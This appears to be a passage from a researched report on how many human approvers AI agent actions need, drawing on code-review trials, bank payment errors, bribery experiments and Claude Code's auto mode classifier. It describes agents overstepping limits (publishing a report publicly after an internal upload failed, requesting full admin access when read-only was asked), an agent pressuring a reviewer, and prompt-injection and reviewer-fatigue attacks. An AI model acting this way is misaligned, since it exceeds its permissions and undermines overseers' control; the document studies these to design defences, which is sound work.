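Recordings of real incidents are even more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Philpot and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This doesn't contradict the laboratory results, since each additional bystander is also another possible helper.

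Approvers are more like Darley and Latané's students than like witnesses to a street fight, because a dangerous command looks much like a harmless one, the damage may appear weeks later in another department, and approvers usually can't see what their colleagues are doing. Unlike the students, an approver has a named duty. The bystander research applies much more directly when nobody has that duty and a request simply goes to "the platform team".

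At Meta, a programmer who wants a code change reviewed can ask a particular colleague or a whole team, and the change can go ahead once one reviewer accepts it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a request went to a team, its members were leaving it to one another. They ran a randomised trial with 12,500 of Meta's programmers. For half of them, whenever they asked only a team, the software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers that its recommendation system ranked highest.

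Naming a person cut the time a change spent waiting for a reviewer or under review by 11.6%, not counting the author's own delays. Reviewers did not spend measurably less time looking at each change, which suggests they weren't rushing. Rigby and colleagues also found no slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, although one developer had objected that the newly named reviewers would neglect their other reviews. Meta then adopted the practice for every change assigned only to a team.

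The trial measured speed but not the number of faults caught. It also combined naming with better matching, because the system favoured people who had spent time on the same author's earlier work, and a randomly chosen team member might not have been as quick. The trial is good evidence for putting a name on each request, but each request needed only one acceptance from several possible approvers, so the trial didn't test whether two named people in a row would each read carefully.

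| Arrangement | Closest evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of a team may approve | Rigby and colleagues, bystander experiments | nobody picks up the request |
| Two people review at once, judged as a team | *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | both check less |
| A second person sees the first approval | Cymek | the second checks less |
| A person reviews what a reliable agent proposes | Skitka | the person relies on the agent |

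In an ordinary approval chain of an operator and then a team lead, the last two rows apply together, because both people are checking a usually reliable agent and the lead also knows that the operator approved.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

Loafing reduces the value of an extra safeguard. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can even make a system less safe. Sagan was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites, and gave three reasons why this might backfire.

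Safeguards can fail for the same reason, or introduce new ways to fail. An extra guard, for example, might be working for the thieves. This applies only partly to stacked approvals. If every approver must agree, a corrupt third approver can't release an action that an honest operator has refused. But if the organisation gives each new approver a login that can also run commands or change the approval rules, a dishonest approver, or someone who steals the login, can bypass the approval step. Approvers don't need the right to carry out an action in order to refuse it.

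Sagan's next reason is shirking, the loafing that the Berlin experiments later measured. Cymek and colleagues summarise the calculation as showing that if each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams decline and eventually do worse than one person. That pattern appears if one person alone catches 90% of errors and each addition lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points.

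| People checking | Each one catches | Together, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% |

The 15% is an assumption, and there is no reason to expect each extra person to have the same effect. The table also treats misses as independent, which makes larger groups look better than they are. Still, the best group size in the table is two or three, and a fifth signature looks harmful, even with very good reviewers.

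The last reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. An organisation that trusts its two signatures might let an agent work on the live database instead of confining it to a copy. Suppose a second approver raises the catch rate from 60% to 84%, so that 16 of every 100 harmful actions proposed get through instead of 40. If the agent's wider permissions lead it to propose two and a half times as many harmful actions, the gain disappears. When dependence between the approvers is high, the catch rate reaches only 72%, and an increase of about 40% in harmful proposals would cancel the gain.

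Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with agents, and companies may take some of the extra risk deliberately. A company can reasonably use a better safeguard to get more work out of its agent, but it is a mistake to count both the added safety and the extra freedom as benefits, because the freedom may have cancelled out the safety. When somebody proposes wider permissions because "two people approve everything", whoever decides should consider the approvers' measured catch rate.

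### Who takes the blame after harm

Several signatures also make it harder to say who was responsible when something goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

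Thompson argued for judging people individually, by what they contributed, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently. Thompson rejected the usual alternatives of blaming whoever ranks highest, which ignores what everyone else knew and did, and blaming the group as a whole, which lets each member escape responsibility.

Keeping each person answerable is in one respect easier in an approval chain than in government. Either the operator or the team lead could have stopped the hypothetical database deletion by refusing, so neither can say that their approval made no difference. It is harder to judge what each could have known. The thirty-day window was too short to show either of them the quarterly invoicing, though either might have asked the finance department. Whoever chose that window also contributed to the deletion, even though they didn't sign anything.

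Investigators can easily miss that last person, because a signature is much easier to find than a design decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on the social effects of technology, calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and a moral crumple zone is a person who protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure, despite having had only limited control over what the technology did.

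One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. An approver who reads "remove unused table" is in a similar position, because the text describes the intended action but doesn't show whether the table is actually unused.

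Elish argues from a few well-known accidents, which can't show how common such misplaced blame is. The idea also doesn't excuse every human in the loop. An approver who didn't read the invoicing program listed on the screen had real control and failed to use it. But people who see only a short description, like one group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, have much less control. Requiring three such people to approve in turn adds three people to blame without giving any of them more control over the agent.

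This kind of blame differs from the feedback that kept up people's effort in Berlin, where participants expected to hear about failures they could have found. Someone who fears punishment for failures they could not have seen has good reason to protect themselves, perhaps by refusing anything unfamiliar or by asking for another signature to share the blame. As more people sign, each feels a little less responsible.

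### Giving each signature an owner and a job

Every action should have one named owner, who answers for the decision as a whole. For the database deletion, this could be the operator, if the operator is required to find out who uses the table before forwarding the request. The other approvers still take part in the decision and answer for narrower matters, but the owner can't assume that a question nobody has asked is someone else's responsibility. If the owner is away, Meta's trial suggests that the request should go to another named person rather than to the whole team.

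Giving each approver a different question helps prevent correlated misses. It also removes a main cause of loafing, because each answer no longer duplicates a colleague's work. A lead who has to state whether and how quickly the company can restore the table can't get the answer from the operator's approval. If the organisation can't think of a different question for a third approver, it probably doesn't need that approver.

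Approvers also need individual results, and need to know in advance that they will get them. If the results never arrive, approvers will presumably stop expecting them. Real incidents are too rare to provide enough results, so most will have to come from planted tests. Each person's report should list the harmful actions they approved and the harmless ones they refused, and a reviewer in a pair should see their own score as well as the pair's. None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether feedback keeps working over months.

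This conflicts somewhat with hiding verdicts. Cymek had expected people who check first to keep up their effort when a colleague can see and evaluate their decisions, which hiding those decisions prevents. But people in the blinded experiments didn't loaf either, so hiding verdicts does little harm. Revealing the answers and reasons after both approvers have decided still lets each evaluate the other's work.

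None of this is fair, or likely to work, unless the approver can refuse. The operator's manager should have to record a reason before overruling the finance department's "no". Given what Beck and colleagues found, refusing should take no more effort than approving. An approver who refuses because of a reasonable doubt should not be penalized if the action turns out to have been harmless.

That authority includes enough time to review each request. At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, someone with 300 requests a day would need more than three hours to decide on them with full logs. An organisation that allows only one hour has in effect decided that most requests will go unread. It should either send that person fewer requests or stop counting the signature as a check. The log should also record exactly what each approver saw, so that investigators can tell after an incident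 whether an approver ignored a warning or was never shown it.

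## Two signatures against payment mistakes and bribery

On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that mistakenly sent almost $900 million out of the bank. Citibank sued to recover the money, which left an unusually full public record of what each approver saw and believed. Banks require extra signatures to prevent such mistakes and to stop staff from stealing or taking bribes. An approval chain can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other. The evidence on bribery comes mainly from laboratory games.

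### How three people approved the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day, about $7.8 million in total. The outstanding principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years.

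The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a federal appeal judgment that takes most of its facts from the trial court, describes how the mistake happened. The easiest way to carry out the exchange in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep the money in the bank.

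By default, Flexcube wired every payment out. To hold back the principal, the user had to enter the wash account in the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields. This was in the bank's manual, but all three people in the chain believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough.

The bank's "six-eye" procedure required a "maker" to enter the payment, a "checker" to verify it and an "approver" to give final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware.

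| Time | Person | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15 to 5:45 p.m. | Maker | Filled in only the PRINCIPAL field, then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account |
| After 5:45 p.m. | Checker | Reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was "set to Wash" |
| Soon after | Approver | Replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." |
| About 6 p.m. | Checker | Got a warning that funds would leave the bank, and clicked "YES" |
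| 6:53 p.m. | Maker | Sent the checker screenshots that listed the $894 million as paid, without noticing a problem |

Nothing in the record suggests that the three approved without looking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a screenshot from the trial judgment in which the user had clearly directed the principal to an internal account. The approvers checked that the entry matched what everyone meant to do, and it did. None of them knew that the software would do something else. This is the extreme case of correlated misses, and a fourth approver with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

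The warning didn't help either. It appeared only to the checker, after the approver had agreed, and it didn't give an amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would presumably have produced the same warning. A warning that read "About $902 million will leave the bank" would have been much harder to click through, because everyone expected $7.8 million.

The checker found the mistake the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits that began at around 9 a.m. The checker quickly saw huge discrepancies and emailed the approver at 9:37. The checker had no new training and still believed that the entry was correct, so only the information on the screen had changed.

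Even then, the approver told colleagues that the software's wash account function wasn't working. The approver learned about the two empty fields only later in the day. Citibank sent its first requests for the money at about 2:25 p.m.

Many lenders had a strong reason to keep the money. Revlon was close to collapse, and shares of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. The trial judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. In September 2022 the Second Circuit set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the trial court. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

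### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, Financial Times). A sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

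A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error. The bank processed it at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the transaction was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. Citi said the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts, and that its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

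The approvers' failure seems different from the one in the Revlon case, where someone could read the entry carefully and still approve it. Anyone who read the figure of $81 trillion should have known it was wrong. Gandel and Franklin don't say what the second official's screen showed, so the official may not have read the amount, or the screen may have displayed it badly. Software could have prevented this mistake without any reviewer by refusing amounts larger than the bank's total assets.

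### Checking the effect of a payment

In both cases, the successful check was of account balances. A balance shows what the software did, while a payment request shows only what somebody typed, which reviewers naturally compare with what they intended. The Revlon checker could therefore find the mistake while still misunderstanding Flexcube. The discrepancy was also easy to notice, whereas an approver the evening before would have had to think to ask about two empty fields.

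However, balances change only after a payment, so checking them cannot stop a mistaken one. In the $81 trillion case, the delay did little damage because the bank could reverse an entry in its own books. The Revlon wires had gone out about 15 hours before the checker looked, and Citibank had to ask other firms to return the money.

A designer can get much of the benefit by putting a reversible step before the irreversible one. In the invented database case, the agent could first block access to the table while keeping its contents, and delete it only after a full quarter. When the invoicing program failed, the finance department would complain and the company could restore access. This would have caught the mistake even though neither approver knew about the invoices. The failed program would still be a nuisance. This approach also doesn't work for actions such as sending a confidential email,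 which nobody can take back.

We know about these two cases only because the signatures failed, so they can't show how many payment mistakes extra signatures prevent. Gandel and Franklin also cite an internal Citi report that counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. The report defines a near miss as a case where the bank processed a wrong amount but eventually recovered the money, so the count leaves out every wrong payment that an approver stopped. US banks also don't have to report near misses to regulators. Although the two cases are good evidence of how stacked approvals fail, they don't show that banks would do better without them.

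### Bribing two officials instead of one

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the effect of a second signature on bribery with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that it made bribery easier. One would expect it to make bribery harder, because a briber has to win over two people and either can refuse.

Each participant played either a briber or an official. In every round, the briber could offer up to 12 units of play money, each worth five cents. The experimenter tripled the offer, to reflect the idea that money means more to a poor official than to a wealthy client. An official who accepted then chose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost the public 24. Depending on the session, the public's loss fell on four other participants or came out of a donation to Doctors Without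 Borders.

Participants kept the same partners for ten rounds. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the choice against the corrupt deal stood, so either member could veto the deal.

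| Arrangement | Corrupt deals, as a share of possible deals | Initial disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal | Corrupt deals if the first refusal had stood (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | – | – |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 73% | 24% |
| Two officials splitting the tripled bribe | 42% | 53% | 22% |

Pairs of officials completed far more corrupt deals than single officials did. If two officials who each agree to a corrupt deal 25% of the time decided independently, both would agree only about 6% of the time. That figure would be somewhat higher if we account for large bribes tempting both at once.

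The last column shows that pairs who agreed on the favour from the start account for about as many corrupt deals as single officials made. The increase came from officials who first refused and then gave way. This calculation is rough, because each round influenced the next and firmer refusals would have changed what bribers offered.

The messages help explain why people gave way. Schikora sorted them into 132 statements, of which only 12% mentioned the harm to others. Arguments about how to earn more from the briber made up 56%, including some that also mentioned the harm. For example, one official might point out that refusing now would mean no bribe in the next round.

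In the game, an official who wants quick money does best to take the bribe and do nothing in return, so corrupt deals last only if the official sees that favours bring further bribes. Pairs seem to have worked this out better than individuals. Refusing the favour could therefore mean cheating the briber rather than being honest. An approver who wants to profit from a fraudulent payment has to approve it, because the fraud makes money only if the payment goes through.

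The experiment included just 28 pairs of officials. The differences between pairs and single officials were statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €14.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in Germany and China. The published data cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. Groups of three, whose members could talk but had to agree on one decision, played the briber and the official. Groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering bribes and in taking them.

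Other experiments support the four-eyes rule. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch applied it to bribers, so that two of them had to agree before any money changed hands. The rule had no effect when people played a single round, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these bribers couldn't communicate. The groups in the two experiments that found more corruption could communicate.

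Horten, then a master's student at the University of Passau, tested whether communication explains the difference. Each group of three consisted of a firm and two officials. The firm could offer the officials a bribe, and it got its favour only if both accepted. In half of the conditions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first. The 177 participants changed groups after each of five rounds and received snacks instead of money.

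| Officials' response to a bribe | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average official accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| One accepted, one refused | 50% | 21% |

Without the chat, each official accepted about half the time, as if independently of the other, and both accepted a quarter of the time. The chat hardly changed how willing the average official was to accept, but it made the two officials agree more often, so more bribes got past both. If a refusal counts as a catch, the degree of dependence *a* in Yang and Park's formula rose from about zero to 57%.

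That is a small student project with almost nothing at stake, and its significance tests don't appear to allow for the same people playing several rounds. But it isolates the effect of communication better than a comparison between separate experiments can. Discussion increased joint refusals here as well, which adds to Schikora's result. So talking doesn't always favour the corrupt side, though it does reduce the protection that comes from two people deciding separately.

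Repeated play can increase or reduce bribery. In Schikora's game, it gave bribers and officials time to build a profitable relationship. The bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game also played repeatedly, but they couldn't discuss a plan, and their bribes fell. The games differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much of the contrast comes from communication.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* that a four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption because it made a deal less certain. The benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. A second signature may therefore deter a stranger but not someone who knows which colleagues will help and what they want in return.

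Whether the approvers profit also matters. In Schikora's experiment, both officials shared in the gains from a corrupt deal, so neither had a financial reason to protect the public. When they had to split the bribe, corrupt deals fell only slightly, from 47% to 42%, and bribers made larger offers. An approver with no stake in the action would be a better safeguard than a second one who gains from it, though none of these experiments tested such an approver.

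The games probably understate how much a second signature deters real insiders. Each official automatically had a partner and could not report anyone. At work, an employee who wants help with a fraud has to approach a colleague, who may refuse and tell a manager. Schikora's game replaced the risk of punishment with a fixed cost of four units, whereas a real accomplice could lose a job or go to prison.

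### What carries over to AI agents

The Revlon payment closely resembles a request an agent might make. Suppose an agent, acting as the maker, enters the payment, fills in one field instead of three, and writes "principal set to the wash account" in its summary. An operator and a manager who read that summary would be no better able to catch the mistake than Citibank's approvers were. An agent might read the manual and fill in all three fields, but the approvers shouldn't rely on that. At least one of them needs to know how the software will treat the entry, or to see a preview of how much money will leave the bank.

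Replacing the maker with an agent also removes a person who might have objected to a fraud. A six-eye procedure with an agent as maker involves only two people. A dishonest operator who instructs the agent to pay a false invoice has to persuade or deceive only one other person. The agent may refuse an obviously fraudulent instruction, but it often can't tell that an ordinary-looking invoice is false.

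The experiments on bribery also complicate the earlier case for a "hold and discuss" button. It helps against honest mistakes, but a private discussion also gives a dishonest person a chance to persuade the other. In Schikora's data, about half of the corrupt deals that pairs made came about because someone changed their mind. The approval system should log the discussion as well as each person's first answer. If someone refuses and then changes their mind, the request could go to a person outside the team. This would somewhat delay harmless requests that were first refused because of a misunderstanding.

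Changing the second approver can also help. Schikora notes that anti-corruption bodies recommend staff rotation alongside the four-eyes rule. If software picks the second approver at random from qualified people, the operator can't build a relationship with one colleague or know in advance whom to persuade. Random selection works badly for actions that only one specialist understands. In those cases, the specialist could answer the technical question while a randomly chosen person from another department gives the second approval.

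An agent can put pressure on an approver even when its operator is honest. During cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a human reviewer refused an agent's request to approve a harmful change, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. One refusal can't show how often reviewers would refuse, and the institute describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. An organisation can make refusal easier by letting the agent reach approvers only through the approval system, where other people can see everything it writes. If a request for consent arrives any other way, approvers should stop the action and report it.

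## Choosing which actions need more than one approver

Most of an agent's actions are harmless and easy to undo, so a second approver for them takes up time and prevents little harm. Designers can find the exceptions using the inequality for adding an approver, *hsL* > (1 − *h*)*fB* + *c*. The loss *L* depends on how much harm an action can do and whether anyone can undo it. The harmful share *h* depends on how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong. Even with rough figures, designers can sort actions by reversibility, size of harm and likelihood of error.

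### Sorting the actions

Some actions should never reach an approver, because the agent doesn't need to be able to take them. For example, if the agent works only on a copy of the database, it can't delete the live one, so no approver has to catch the deletion.

For the other actions, reversibility is the best criterion to start with. An action is reversible only if someone will notice the problem in time and still have the means to undo it. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them along with the database.

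Size of harm means the worst plausible result, which may be much worse than the usual one. Limits also have to cover totals, because an agent that can refund up to $100 without approval can give away $9,000 in a hundred refunds of $90.

Likelihood of error is the hardest to estimate. It rises when a task is new to the agent, when the agent has read emails or web pages that could contain hostile instructions, and when the right answer depends on something the agent can't see, such as who uses a database table. A high likelihood is a good reason to add an approver, but a low estimate is a weaker reason to remove one from an irreversible action, because few organisations have enough experience to know that errors are rare.

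| Action | Can the company undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's working copy | Yes, in seconds | A few minutes' work | None |
| Block access to a table that seems unused | Yes, once someone complains | A late invoice run | One |
| Pay a known supplier the usual amount | Often | The payment | One |
| Delete the table and its backups | No | Permanent loss of records | Two |
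| Change a supplier's bank details before a large payment | Rarely | The whole payment, possibly to a fraudster | Two, from different departments |
| Change the approval rules | Yes, but too late | Any later action runs unchecked | The agent can't do this |

Software outside the agent should apply these rules. If the agent labels its own requests, a mistaken agent will mislabel some, and a manipulated one may mislabel those that matter. An approver should also be able to ask for a second opinion on any request, since optional double-checks at the Sydney hospital were associated with fewer errors, while mandatory ones showed no clear benefit.

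### An extra reviewer for the riskiest code changes

Meta tested a policy of this kind on its programmers' code in a randomised trial, adding a reviewer to the riskiest 5% of changes (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, 2026). A language model trained on Meta's past code changes identified these by estimating how likely each was to cause an incident.

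The trial ran for five weeks. Software randomly assigned 7,981 risky changes to the usual review and 7,813 to the new process, which automatically added the reviewer whom a recommendation system ranked highest. Authors who tried to put a change into use without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer saw a warning. They could get past it by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix, or by adding a plan for switching the change off safely. They could also avoid the extra review by reworking the change until its risk score fell below the threshold.

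| Outcome | Difference from the usual review | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% | 0.01 |
| Changes ending below the risk threshold | +9.6% | below 0.01 |
| Comments | +6.2% | below 0.01 |
| Long comments (200 characters or more) | +9% | below 0.01 |
| People commenting | +5.6% | below 0.01 |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% | below 0.01 |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +1.0% | below 0.01 |
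| Total processing time | +0.45% | 0.02 |
| Rejections | no significant difference | 0.44 |

These are relative differences. For example, if authors abandoned 10% of risky changes under the usual process, they would abandon about 11.3% under the new one.

The results are encouraging, mostly because the process took so little time. But Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether the changes caused fewer faults once in use. The risk score is a model's estimate, and an author can lower it by making a change safer or perhaps just by making it look more ordinary. Some of the abandoned changes may have been good ones whose authors didn't think another review was worth the trouble, and in an approval chain those would count as false rejections.

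The trial also can't separate the effect of the extra reviewer from the effect of the dialog. Paraspatki and colleagues warn that people may have reacted to being told that a change was risky, regardless of who reviewed it. The reading times make this more plausible. If the added reviewer had usually read the whole change, and everyone else had read as carefully as before, total reading time should have risen by much more than 1%. Either many of the added reviewers did little, or the other reviewers did less because someone else was looking. The trial doesn't show which, but much of the benefit may have come from authors being more careful.

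Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often didn't know the relevant code. Meta built a new system that gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author, and compared it with the old one on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Reviewers recommended by the new system made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, and total reading time rose by 10.8%. The share of changes ending below the risk threshold did not differ significantly. Meta adopted the new system, but the rise in acceptances isn't evidence of closer scrutiny. A reviewer who works closely with the author may share the author's blind spots. Knowing what an action affects is probably a better criterion for choosing approvers than familiarity with the operator.

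In the trial, reviewers assessed code changes and could discuss them with the author. The experiments on agents by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues tested only people reviewing alone, so the value of a second human approver for an agent's actions has to be inferred from code review, hospitals and similar settings.

### Automated checks instead of routine prompts

If people review only the riskiest few per cent of actions, something else has to check the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's fixed permission rules apply first. A classifier then checks each remaining action to see whether it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A designer would use similar criteria to decide which actions need a person's approval.

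Auto mode ignores any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code without a check, such as one allowing every Python command. Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. A company that asks for manual approval may therefore get much less of it than its policy suggests.

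When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An approval chain could treat its most dangerous actions the same way, so that a tired approver can't allow one with a click.

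At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after it had failed to upload the report to an internal drive. In another case, an agent that was told to set up read-only access to billing data requested full administrative control of the account. A reviewer could easily have missed either action in a long list of approval prompts.

The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those in manual mode involved serious unrequested harm. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, but it looked only at accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and the shares depend on how many harmless sessions the systems also flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all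 ten. If they flagged 417 auto mode sessions and 159 manual sessions in total, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

The comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. An auto mode session may therefore contain more actions and more chances to do harm. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions per thousand actions in all sessions.

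Anthropic also commissioned tests by outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of hiding hostile instructions in content the agent would read, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves.

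The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Willison is more worried about hostile instructions than about accidents, and would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. In one of Willison's examples, a third-party package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

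A second human approver probably couldn't either, because both would see the same ordinary command. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the agent can't read customer records or connect to unknown addresses, the malicious program can't send the records to anyone. This is a good reason to restrict what the agent can reach before deciding how many people should approve its actions.

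Vorwerck's interviews with three customers show where some users still want a person to check. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro switches auto mode off when the agent's work touches other teams. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches it off for live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are weak evidence of how well auto mode works. But the exceptions make sense, because mistakes in these areas affect other people and are often hard to undo.

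### How much one reviewer can take on

Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer tires. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tries to find the point where this happens by combining measurements of AI models with a simulation of a human reviewer.

The measurements use 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked. Turan deliberately chose many hard cases. A language model scored the risk of the actions that simple rules couldn't settle. The system could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one to a person too.

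Turan then had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale (Fleiss' kappa) where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but the result suggests that an organisation should decide in advance which actions need approval rather than leave it to each person's judgement of risk.

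The tiring reviewer exists only in the simulation. After ℓ reviews, this reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. A fresh reviewer catches everything. After *C* requests, the catch rate falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
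|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that a study of real people still needs to be done. The 64% and 72% shouldn't guide a real system, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. The safest share to send for review is probably far lower where nearly all actions are harmless. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also generous, given how much Anthropic's testers missed even early in a session.

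An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with *C* = 25, a cautious system sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time after the attacker had added 50 harmless actions. When a system sent only 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until the attacker had added about 100. Requiring two approvals would make both people review the same large number of harmless actions.

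Turan models only one reviewer, but the formula can also compare ways of using two. Suppose 100 requests need review, a harmful request is equally likely to appear at any point, each reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, and the two reviewers' misses are otherwise independent.

| How two people review 100 requests | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Each reviews a different 50 | 13% |
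| Both review all 100 in the same order | 31% |
| Both review all 100 in opposite orders | 9% |

With this much fatigue, adding a second approval in the usual order lets through more than twice as many harmful requests as dividing the work between the approvers. Having the approvers review requests in opposite orders avoids the problem, but only if attention fades as it does here. It apparently didn't among the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial, so an organisation should find out whether its approvers tire before reorganising their queues. Dividing the work is simpler, and leaves time for a second review of the few actions that need one.

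### Where the law requires two people

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Article 14(5), as published by the European Commission, bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

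The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect. The Act's recitals also allow the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggest that automatic logs of the separate checks can be enough.

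The rule doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems of this kind originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cobalt reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several deadlines. The new date for biometric and other stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

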